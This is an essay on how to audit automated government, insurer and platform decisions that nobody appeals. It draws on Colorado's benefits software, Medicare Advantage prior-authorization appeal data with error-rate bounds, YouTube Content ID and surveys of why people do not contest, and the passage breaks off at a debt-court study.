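# How to audit automated decisions that no affected party contests

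## Why errors in uncontested decisions stay hidden

Government agencies, insurers, employers and online platforms use software to make many decisions about individual people, and most people who receive such a decision never appeal it. Auditing these decisions means finding out how many were wrong, and why, without waiting for somebody to object. In September 2004, Colorado began to run Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare through one computer system, the Colorado Benefits Management System. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, recounts that one of the system's coded rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. A patient who was turned down might assume that the office knew its own rules and look for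 another way to pay for treatment. Her file would show a correct refusal, so nobody would have a reason to open it again.

Her refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person or case that software makes, or in effect settles, under rules or a trained model. In Colorado the software settled the decision only in effect, because a caseworker reviewed and finalised what it recommended. California and Texas had the same arrangement, and according to Citron, reviewers in all three states let through vast numbers of wrong results. She attributes this largely to automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer instead of looking for information oneself.

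An affected party is anyone whose money, rights, care or opportunities a decision changes, including people who gain from it. A decision is uncontested if nobody lodges an objection, complaint or appeal against it in the time allowed. An error is a decision that the applicable rules and the true facts did not justify. The applicable rules come from the law or the contract, not the code, so software can run exactly as written and still produce an error every time.

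An error can be a wrongful denial, which is a refusal or penalty that the rules and facts did not justify, or a wrongful grant, which is an unjustified approval or payment. The Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) made both kinds of error when it cut off food stamps for people with past drug convictions, against state law, and gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required of them.

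### Five reasons for silence

People may stay silent because the decision was right. There are at least five other explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Some people never learn that a decision was made about them. The Federal Parent Locator Service, a US system that matches databases to find parents who owe child support, has wrongly matched people with debtors who have the same or a similar name, and some of them heard nothing until the state began to take money from their wages. States can win these cases by default when the accused person does not answer. Citron cites a 1998 Los Angeles Times report that more than 70 per cent of paternity findings in Los Angeles County came by default, and that more than 20 per cent of those defaults involved innocent people. These are old newspaper figures, but if they are correct, at least 14 per cent of the county's paternity findings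 (0.70 × 0.20) were made against innocent people who had not contested them.

The design of a form can also amount to a decision. In 2005, anyone in Florida who wanted public assistance had to apply through a website. State law allowed relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but the website's menu had no option for them. These relatives were in effect refused, but they received no letter that they could appeal.

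Other people know the outcome but cannot judge it. Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, often gave no reason for a refusal beyond the words "Eligibility Denied", and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Under federal law she is homeless despite the short stay with a relative, and that status can raise her allotment, but CBMS classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay, or the code may have wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. The result may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that CBMS prompted caseworkers to answer although no federal or state policy called for it. Neither she nor the caseworker can find out which explanation is right, because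 the system kept no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each step.

Then there is the cost of an appeal. When the parent locator service attached a $206,000 child-support debt to the wrong man, he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. Someone with less at stake may quite sensibly let the matter go. Roughly, she will appeal only if

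p × L > c

where L is what the decision costs her, p is the chance of winning as she sees it, and c is the cost of appealing in money, time and strain. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a faulty rule takes $240 from her, that she puts her chances at one in three, and that a hearing would cost her a day's pay of $100. The appeal is worth $80 to her, so she stays at home. A letter without reasons lowers p further, and so does a hearing officer who presumes that the computer is right.

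Some affected parties gain from the error. The Texas benefits system granted Medicaid and food stamps to applicants whose Social Security number, citizenship or residence nobody had verified. A recipient may not know that a payment breaks the rules, and if she does, she has little reason to report it. Staying silent may hurt her later, because agencies do try to recover money. Colorado's system generated 11,000 overpayment notices with no instructions on what to do about them.

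Sometimes the loss falls on people who are not party to the decision. Taxpayers bear the cost of a wrongful benefit payment, and a job applicant loses a place to a rival whom screening software should have rejected. These people seldom hear of the decision, and if they did, they would usually lack standing, the legal right to challenge it.

Free help or simpler forms can make it easier to appeal for people deterred by the cost or effort. People who never heard of the decision, or could not judge it, can appeal only if they first receive a notice that gives the actual reasons. An agency cannot give those reasons if its software keeps no audit trail. A better appeal process will not prompt appeals from people who were granted something they should have been denied. A legislature could give third parties standing to appeal, but they would still have to learn of a decision addressed to somebody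 else.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes between looking for problems and waiting for complaints in the United States Congress's supervision of federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a selection of agency activity on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress rationally preferred fire alarms, whereas other scholars had taken the scarcity of patrols as a sign of neglect.

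The case for that preference is strong. A patrol takes up the overseer's time and staff, and much of what it checks turns out to be in order. An alarm takes little of the overseer's effort until someone complains, because the people affected are already on the spot and do the watching. Complaints also direct attention to what people care about. Each one identifies a particular grievance that hurt someone enough to make them act, whereas an inspector working from a vaguely worded statute may not recognise a violation until someone explains how it affected them.

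*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) restates the argument that the prospect of complaints will partly deter agencies from straying, and adds that Congress can favour the groups it wants to help by making it easier for them to reach the agency. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) relays the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that oversight takes time and effort but brings members of Congress little electoral reward, and contrasts this with fire-alarm oversight, which makes headlines.

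Most of this also applies to automated decisions. Claimants know facts about their own lives that no inspector knows, and an agency with millions of cases would struggle to recheck them all by hand.

Hall and Miler (2008), summarising the theory, write that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. This is true only if someone notices the harm, has a motive to report it and has the means to do so. Groups differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions. Bawn comments on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins in which one interest group learns without effort what an agency's proposal would do, while another has to work to find out. She interprets the first as an organised interest, such as an industry's producers, and the second as an unorganised one, such as its consumers. People whom a benefits system has turned down are very unorganised, because they do not know one another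 and each sees only their own letter.

Bawn raises the further problem of credibility. People who complain have a stake in the outcome, so the overseer cannot take their reports at face value. An agency that receives many complaints still has to work out which are true.

This does not refute McCubbins and Schwartz's argument for settings where trade associations and unions can pay people to watch agencies, but it does make silence from benefit claimants weak evidence that a system works. Claimants don't notice errors when notices are missing or unexplained, and people wrongly granted benefits have no motive to complain. Third parties without standing cannot challenge a decision even if they notice the error, object to it and can pay to contest it.

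### What automation changes

When caseworkers apply rules by hand, they make different mistakes. One might misread the income limit, and another might lose a payslip. In automated systems, programmers translate policy into tables of coded rules, and a wrong entry produces the same error in every case that meets its conditions. Anyone who finds one such error should therefore expect more of the same kind.

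Translation goes wrong easily. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer, Citron suggests, may be tempted to code the three months and leave out the rest. In Colorado she counts more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007, and hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, attribute such rules more often to mistake or inattention than to intent, which suggests that the agency will often be unaware of them. (Most of these examples concern coded rules. A trained model has no single wrong entry to find, but it too tends to treat similar cases alike, so its errors can also come in groups.)

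Repetition ought to help the fire alarm. A class action in 2007 alleged that California's benefits system had cancelled Medicaid for over 5,000 people because they had not gone through a yearly redetermination of their eligibility, which no law required of them. Suppose that each of 5,000 people had only one chance in a thousand of complaining, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one complaint would be

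1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 0.993

or better than 99 per cent. One complaint, traced back to the rule, could then correct all 5,000 cases.

People affected by the same rule can't be assumed to complain independently, because they tend to get the same unexplained letter from the same office. Whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep the others quiet too. If the rule produces wrongful grants, even 5,000 of them may bring no complaint. If one person does complain, the official who receives the complaint has to recognise that the rule is faulty. If she takes the error for a mistake in one file, she corrects that file and leaves the other 4,999 as they were.

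In 2016, Arkansas's Department of Human Services decided to replace nurses' home assessments of disabled residents with an algorithm, which reduced one amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Recipients sued. Calo and Citron report that, under cross-examination, the agency and its partners admitted that they had failed to detect the errors the litigants uncovered, and that they often lacked the expertise to do so. By then, severely disabled people had gone for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine, and harm that severe is what gets a case to court. Citron had argued in 2008 that milder faults are more likely to survive, and that the invalid rules in Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, might well have stayed hidden had it failed less badly. She cannot count faults that nobody found, but her reasoning seems right. If so, the well-known failures are a selection of the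 worst ones.

American law makes it harder to fund the search for a faulty rule. Courts decide how much of a hearing an agency owes someone under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest and the probable benefit of an extra safeguard against the government's interests, including the cost. Citron argues that the test works poorly for software. A claimant may need an expert to decipher the code and prove it wrong, which is a large fixed cost, but the benefit extends to every decision the code produces. If an expert costs $50,000 and the claimant has $2,000 at stake, the expense looks unreasonable for her case alone. But if the rule took the same amount from 5,000 people, the total at stake is $10 million.

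She proposes "inquisitorial" quality control, in which officials look for errors themselves, to do some of the work that hearings can no longer do. McCubbins and Schwartz would call this a police patrol. Calo and Citron later argued that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise, and that an agency that cannot explain its own software has lost that reason to be trusted.

Finding a faulty rule does not correct the decisions it produced. A Denver newspaper reported problems with cancer patients' Medicaid in May 2005, but Colorado did not fix the rule until March 2007. Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, could not list the people it had found ineligible or whose benefits it had ended, so officials who knew which rule was wrong had no ready way to find the people it had harmed. Calo and Citron write that New York was still using the algorithm that the Arkansas litigants had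 discredited.

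## What appeal records show about decisions nobody appealed

Most organisations that have never audited their decisions still record how many people appealed and how many won. One of the largest such records comes from Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, and under Medicare Advantage a private insurer provides Medicare benefits for a fixed government payment per member. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. This means the doctor asks the insurer to approve the care before it begins, and the insurer approves all of it, part of it (for example, 10 of 14 therapy sessions) or none of it.

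The patient or the doctor can appeal. The insurer hears the appeal first, and if it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 per cent, in full or in part. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF of data that insurers must send to the government. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials (roughly 470,000), and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those (roughly 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials.

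Appeal records don't show how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. A critic who took 80.7 per cent as the insurers' error rate would be guessing about those denials, and so would an insurer who said that patients accepted almost nine denials in ten.

### Nursing-facility denials and the part software played

The contrast is sharper for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, studied admission requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. These insurers cover about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in this kind of care. The insurers denied 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and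 their providers appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, processed half of all the requests. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers processed requests themselves and 9 per cent at other contractors. When naviHealth's denials were appealed, insurers overturned 97 per cent of them. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's, gives an overturn rate of 99.7 per cent for UnitedHealth's own plans. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed were also a concern.

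None of these findings concerns software, although naviHealth is best known for a program called nH Predict. The program uses the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in November 2023, allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

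The company disputes this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only physicians can deny coverage, and they do not rely on nH Predict to do so. The company acknowledges that its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the program to help schedule reviews of patients already in a facility, but says they stopped using it for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. If so, nH Predict had no part in the June 2024 denials.

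That is one party's account, and no court has yet ruled on it. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict and its handling of claims, some from as far back as January 2017, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The court had not certified a class by early September, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and the plaintiffs had until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

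*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4 per cent of nursing-facility requests in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Over the same period, the company was automating parts of its review. One model separated requests that could be approved automatically from those that staff had to examine. In early tests, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to internal committee minutes that the investigators obtained, denials rose because staff found contrary evidence that the original review had missed. If so, the extra denials were correct, but this is the company's own explanation, and the investigators did not recheck the cases.

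Software may therefore have effectively decided many of these denials, or very few. The appeal figures are useful either way, because the arithmetic that follows is the same whether a physician or a program made the decision.

### The range of possible error rates

Suppose, for the moment, that every denial an insurer overturned was wrong and every denial it upheld was right. The error rate among all denials, E, is then

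E = a × r + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the overturn rate, and u is the error rate among the denials nobody appealed. For 2024, a × r is 0.115 × 0.807, so 9.3 per cent of all denials were wrong and came to light. The value of u could be anything. If every unappealed denial was right, E is 9.3 per cent. If every one was wrong, the other 88.5 per cent of denials count as errors as well, and E is 97.8 per cent.

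The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which he calls partial identification, in work such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The analyst first works out the range of answers the data allow without assumptions about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. Without assumptions, the distance between the two bounds is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. More records would not reduce this distance unless people appealed a larger share.

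The same calculation works for other groups of denials. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (KFF, 2026) gives appeal rates for denied stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, such as after a stroke, and in long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, requires prior authorization for few services, and its latest usable appeal figures are from 2022.

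| Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
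| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

Insurers overturned nursing-facility denials more than twice as often as rehabilitation denials, but the two ranges overlap almost completely, so insurers could still have made more mistakes about rehabilitation.

The table also covers only denials. In 2024 insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full, and no patient appeals against an approval. If the calculation includes these approvals, the error rate for all decisions could be anything from 0.7 to 99.8 per cent. Insurers look for wrongful approvals themselves, since they pay for them. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CVS, another large insurer, tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that it approved too many cases the company would have denied, which CVS called "Mistake" approvals.

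### Narrowing the range

It is plausible that people tend to appeal the denials that are most clearly wrong. If so, the unappealed denials are wrong no more often than the appealed ones, so u and E are both at most 80.7 per cent. This narrows the range for E to between 9.3 and 80.7 per cent.

A critic who takes 80.7 per cent as the error rate of all denials makes the strong assumption that appealed and unappealed denials are wrong equally often. That would be true if patients decided at random whether to appeal.

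The lower bound is harder to raise. If unappealed denials are wrong at least a quarter as often as appealed ones, E is at least 27.1 per cent. But nothing in the appeal record supports choosing a quarter over a tenth. To justify either figure, auditors have to review a sample of the unappealed files, as the Inspector General's office did with a random sample of denials in a 2022 report.

Manski also showed that if several groups have the same error rate, that rate must lie within each group's range. If this were true of the three kinds of facility in the table, their shared error rate would be between 17.1 and 77.0 per cent. The assumption is a poor one here, because insurers denied 12 per cent of requests for nursing facilities and 65 per cent for long-term care hospitals, under different medical criteria. It might be reasonable for offices that use the same software on similar claimants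 but differ in how easily people can appeal.

In the KFF data, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80 per cent. If the earlier appellants had included nearly everyone with a good case, the additional appeals should have lowered the overturn rate. This suggests that more wrongful denials remain among those nobody has appealed. The evidence is weak because insurers' practices changed over those years, and we can infer little from it about people who would not appeal even if the share doubled.

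### Why the people who appeal are unusual

The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein described the general problem in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They argued that court verdicts reveal very little about the much larger number of disputes that never reach trial.

In their model, each side estimates how the case compares with the standard that the court will apply. If the defendant was plainly at fault, both sides see it and settle. If he plainly was not, the claimant gives up or takes a token sum. The two sides go to trial only if the claimant is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant, that is, if

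Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

where Pp is the claimant's estimate of her own chance of winning, Pd is the defendant's estimate of that same chance, C is what a trial would cost the two of them together, S is what a settlement would cost them, and J is the sum at stake. If a trial costs $30,000 more than a settlement and $100,000 is at stake, their estimates have to differ by more than 30 percentage points. Such disagreements mostly arise in close cases. When both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate fairly accurately, claimants win about half of the trials, whether sound claims are common or rare among all disputes.

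Medicare Advantage appeals do not end in a fifty-fifty split, but this is consistent with the model. Trial statistics leave out cases in which the defendant gives in before trial, while appeal statistics count a case in which the insurer gives in as an overturned denial. The 80.7 per cent overturn rate therefore includes the equivalent of both verdicts and settlements.

Because patients choose which denials to appeal, appeal records alone still can't show how many denials were wrong. At the 2024 rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 115 appeals, with 93 denials overturned and 22 upheld. Those results could occur if 807 of the 1,000 denials were wrong and every patient was equally likely to appeal. They could also occur if only 150 were wrong and patients appealed 93 of those (62 per cent) but only 22 of the 850 correct ones (under 3 per cent).

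The second possibility seems closer to how doctors behave, since a doctor who knows the coverage rules can save her effort for denials that break them. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), however, health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people in cognitive decline may be especially badly placed to appeal. Some of them will have had the strongest claim to a nursing-facility bed. If there are enough such patients, even the modest assumption that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones could be false.

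An insurer could also influence who appeals. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could properly use such predictions to recheck weak denials before sending them. It could also use them to deny care where it expected no appeal, and its appeal record would then look better as its decisions got worse. The subcommittee did not report that UnitedHealthcare had used such predictions on patients.

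### Why an overturned denial may not have been wrong

The insurers object to counting every overturned denial as an error, as the discussion so far has done. Their trade association, AHIP, told Connole that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office has sent information that the original request lacked. It also complained that the Inspector General had not separated administrative denials, such as those for missing documents, from denials on medical grounds.

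The objection has some force, but how much depends on the rules. If the rules make a document a condition of coverage, a denial without it was correct when it was made. If the document is only evidence of a need the patient already had, the facts never justified the denial, even though the reviewer could not have known that. An auditor should count this second kind of denial as wrongful and look for a remedy in how the insurer collects documents. A patient's condition may also worsen between the denial and the appeal, in which case both decisions can be right.

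An insurer may also concede an appeal that it thinks it should win. If it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer then disagrees, that counts against the plan's star rating (a public quality score). KFF suggests that an insurer which expects few appeals might prefer to concede them than risk a lower rating. Conceding also costs more for some services than others. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023 and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital. Insurers conceded 95 per cent of appeals about nursing facilities and 36 per cent of those about long-term care hospitals. The gap is consistent with insurers conceding partly to save trouble, though they may simply have made worse decisions about nursing facilities.

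Insurers now have to publish appeal results for other kinds of coverage too, which allows a rough comparison for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67 per cent covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7 per cent in 2024. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which an upheld denial goes automatically to an outside reviewer. The Inspector General's office has suggested that insurers check their denials more closely at the first appeal when they expect outside review, which might explain the higher rate.

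Automatic outside review cannot fully explain high overturn rates. UnitedHealth overturned 81 per cent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, where no such review follows, while the other Medicaid insurers overturned between 22 and 48 per cent. Rates also varied widely where every insurer follows the same rules. For inpatient rehabilitation in Medicare Advantage, they ran from 14 to 86 per cent depending on the insurer, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. An overturn rate reflects an insurer's policy on appeals as well as the quality of its first decisions, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

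If half of the overturned denials were correct when the insurer made them, the lower bound for 2024 falls from 9.3 to about 4.6 per cent. The upper bound is also uncertain, because it assumes that the denials upheld on appeal were correct. Those are 2.2 per cent of all denials, and in most of them the insurer first reviewed its own decision. If they were all wrong, the upper bound rises to 100 per cent.

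Yaver proposes that insurers record a reason for every reversal, so that an auditor can tell a bad denial from a late document or a corrected billing code. This would cost insurers little and make the lower bound much more trustworthy. Auditors also need the number of appeals. Insurers have to publish the new metrics only as percentages, so anyone with only those figures knows r but not a and cannot calculate the bounds. An insurer that reports zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

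### How well complaints find errors

To learn how many errors complaints catch, an auditor needs a second source of information about the same cases. Researchers have used a second source on a large scale to study injuries in hospitals. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewers checked the 1984 medical records of a random sample of New York hospital patients for injuries caused by negligent treatment. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), by Russell Localio and colleagues, matched those patients to statewide records of malpractice claims.

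The reviewers found that negligence had injured 280 of some 30,000 patients. Eight of the 280 had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53 per cent of patients injured by negligence had filed claims, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 per cent. A hospital that relied on claims to find injuries caused by negligence would have missed about 98 in every 100.

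The claims were also a poor guide to which patients had been negligently injured. The researchers found 47 claims in the same group of patients, and 39 came from patients in whose records the reviewers had seen no negligent injury. Troyen Brennan and colleagues followed up the claims in 1996 and found that their outcomes were a poor guide too. Defendants paid in 5 of the 9 closed cases where the reviewers had found negligence, and in 10 of the 24 where they had found no injury from treatment. Permanent disability was the only factor that significantly predicted payment.

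In the study's matched records, 1.53 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed claims. Dividing the statewide totals, 3,570 claims by an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries, gives about 13 per cent, which is too high because most claims came from other patients. An auditor who divides successful appeals by an estimated number of errors can overestimate the share of affected people who appeal in the same way, unless she checks that the appeals and the errors concern the same people.

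The 1.5 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for benefits or insurance. A malpractice suit needs a lawyer and can take years, while a Medicare Advantage appeal can succeed in days, so appeals presumably catch a larger share of errors than lawsuits do. The reviewers' judgments are also an imperfect benchmark, because they worked from written records and doctors often disagree about what counts as negligence. Some of the 39 claims may therefore have had merit.

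### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube uses a program called Content ID to make copyright decisions. A record company or film studio gives YouTube a copy of its work, and the program compares every new upload with it. When it finds a match, it applies the action the rights holder chose in advance, without anyone needing to look at the video. That action is usually to collect the video's advertising income, but it may be to block the video.

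YouTube's first copyright transparency report, for the first half of 2021, counted more than 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed about 0.5 per cent of them and won about 60 per cent of those disputes, or some 2.2 million. The share of all claims that were wrong could therefore lie anywhere between 0.3 per cent, if every undisputed claim was right, and 99.8 per cent, if every undisputed claim was wrong. By 2024 the yearly total had passed two billion, and uploaders still disputed fewer than one claim in a hundred.

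Content ID's dispute rate of half a per cent may partly reflect accuracy, since matching a recording against a reference copy is easier than judging whether someone needs nursing care. But an uploader whose video earns a few cents has almost nothing to gain from disputing even a plainly wrong claim. Content ID also cannot tell whether a critic has quoted a film clip lawfully, so we should expect it to repeat at least that kind of error.

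Uploaders' wins are hard to interpret for the same reason as in Medicare Advantage. A dispute goes first to the rights holder who made the claim. If the rights holder does not answer within 30 days, the claim lapses and the uploader wins. The 2.2 million claims that uploaders defeated therefore include some that were mistaken and some that nobody defended.

YouTube differs from an insurer in who watches for the opposite error, which for Content ID is a missed copy. The rights holder loses money when that happens, and can search the site for the copy and demand its removal. A studio with a legal department will do that often, but an independent musician may never learn that the copy exists.

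## Surveys and field experiments on why people do not contest

Appeal records show how many people let a decision stand, but not why. To find out, researchers have surveyed people who did not appeal and sent extra letters to randomly selected people to see whether the letters increase responses.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. In naming, a person recognises that something has harmed her. In blaming, she holds another party at fault and believes that something could be done about it. In claiming, she tells that party and asks for a remedy. If the other side refuses, or delays long enough, the claim becomes a dispute.

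"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" uses the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For years these men took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the job. They named the injury when they came to see the condition as a problem, and blamed someone when they held their employer or the manufacturer responsible.

An automated decision can stop a person at any of these steps. Suppose a benefits program counts a woman's wages twice and pays her $60 a month too little. She can hardly name the error if her letter gives only the final amount. If the payment does look low, she may attribute it to a form she sent in late or a rule she assumes is the law, and blame nobody. If she does blame the office, she may still not claim because she doesn't know that she can, doesn't know whom to write to, or expects to lose.

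The share of errors that lead to a claim is therefore a product:

n × b × k

where n is the share of wronged people who notice the harm, b is the share of those who blame someone for it, and k is the share of those who then claim. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 40 per cent notice, 70 per cent of those blame the office, and 30 per cent of those claim. The office then hears about 8.4 per cent of its errors. If a reform persuaded every aggrieved person to claim, it would still hear about only 28 per cent.

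Felstiner and his co-authors thought that most people drop out early and that naming may be the most important step. They also saw that naming is hard to study, because asking someone whether a decision harmed her may make her think it did. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, warned that in surveys of grievances many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded".

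An auditor can avoid this problem by starting from the case files. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that a researcher can identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, whether or not the buyers have noticed anything. An auditor could similarly find wrong decisions in a sample of files, then interview the people affected to estimate n, b and k separately. The health insurance surveys described next start with people who report a problem, so they provide some information about b and k but very little about n.

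### Surveys of people whose insurer refused to pay

In February and March 2023, KFF (2023) interviewed a nationally representative sample of 3,605 American adults with health insurance. Eighteen per cent said that in the past year their insurance had not paid for care that they had received and thought was covered. This wording leaves out anyone who failed at the naming step, such as a patient who wrongly accepted that her plan excluded a scan, and it includes people whose plan did exclude the care. Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023) analysed this group in *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims* and acknowledge that the survey cannot show how often the denials were incorrect.

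Only 15 per cent of the group filed a formal appeal, but 84 per cent took some action over their biggest insurance problem, such as calling the insurer or asking a doctor for help. For some of them, that problem may not have been the denied claim. Still, most of the people who never appealed had not simply accepted what happened. Appeal records do not distinguish people who only called the insurer from people who agreed with the decision.

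KFF also asked whether the law lets patients take an insurer's refusal to cover needed care to somebody outside the company, either a government agency or an independent medical expert. Forty per cent said yes, 9 per cent said no and 51 per cent were not sure. When Consumer Reports (2015) asked privately insured people a similar question, 72 per cent were unsure. Among KFF respondents whose claims had been denied, 69 per cent did not know whether they had appeal rights.

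These figures probably overstate how much ignorance keeps people from appealing. The question is about outside review, and someone unsure about that may still know that she can complain to her insurer. Her doubts may also be reasonable. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, federal rules restrict outside review to denials based on medical necessity, which one study found made up 5 per cent of all denials.

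The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 from July to October 2025. Twenty-one per cent said that an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. About half of this group appealed. Those who did not appeal often said that it would make no difference, that they were unsure of their right to appeal, or that they did not know whom to contact.

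Half is far more than KFF's 15 per cent. The populations differ, and so does what counts as an appeal. The Commonwealth Fund uses "appealing" and "challenging" a denial interchangeably, so its respondents may have included phone calls that KFF recorded separately from formal appeals. People who answer surveys may also be unusually willing to appeal. The response rate was 14.4 per cent in the part of the sample recruited by postal address, and people who don't open letters from their insurer may well ignore letters from pollsters too. The pollsters weighted the results to correct for non-response, but weighting by characteristics such as age cannot fully correct for a habit of ignoring letters.

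Nearly nine in ten of those with a denial held the insurer responsible, so the people who did not contest mostly stopped at the claiming step rather than at blaming. I would not expect the same from people turned down by a benefits office. These patients knew that somebody qualified disagreed with the insurer, because a doctor had recommended the care, whereas a food stamp claimant usually has only the denial letter.

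The belief that an appeal would change nothing seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Among people who appealed a refusal to approve care in advance, 30 per cent got the recommended care and another 25 per cent got approval for something else. People who did not appeal may have had weaker cases, so their chances may have been lower.

Ignorance of the process seems especially common among poorer and younger people. An earlier Commonwealth Fund survey from 2023 asked insured adults who had not challenged a medical bill why they hadn't, and let them select several reasons. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reports that over half of those on low incomes, and over half of the younger adults, had not known their rights or whom to contact.

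What people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. In KFF's survey, 79 per cent of insured adults said they would be likely to use a free public programme that helps with insurance problems and appeals, but only 3 per cent of those who had had a problem said they had contacted one. Some states have no such programme, which explains part of the gap. To learn whether information changes what people do, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others.

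### Letters to people sued over debts

The best-known experiment on why people do not contest took place in a debt court. Most defendants in American debt-collection lawsuits do not respond, and those who don't usually lose by default, whether or not they owe the money. Public Citizen describes a study by Raba and Jimenez of 2.2 million California court records, in which 90 per cent of cases ended without the defendant taking part.

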